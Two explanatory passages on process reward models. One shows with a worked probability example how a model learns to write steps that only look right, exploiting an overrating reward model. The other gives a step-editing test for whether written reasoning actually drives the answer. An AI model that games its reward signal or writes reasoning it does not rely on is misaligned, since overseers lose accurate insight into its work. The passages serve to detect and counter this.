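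A model may also learn to write steps that merely look right. Suppose a reward model gives top marks to 1 in 100 flawed solutions. If a problem is so hard that all 500 attempts are flawed, the chance that at least one gets top marks is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99\%$$

and the system will choose a flawed solution with an excellent score. Training a model on these scores has a similar effect, because it reinforces whatever the reward model overrates. Where possible, developers can check steps with a calculator or a proof checker, which ignores style. They can also have people grade a sample of steps that they never use for training. If the reward model's scores rise but the people's grades do not, the model is learning appearances.

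A model may write a correct step without using it to produce the answer. Developers can test this by changing "12 × 15 = 180" to "12 × 15 = 170" in the model's text and letting the model continue. If the answer doesn't change, the model either redid the calculation or never relied on the written step. If it never relied on the step, training on step labels has corrected the text but may not have corrected the part of the network that calculates the answer.
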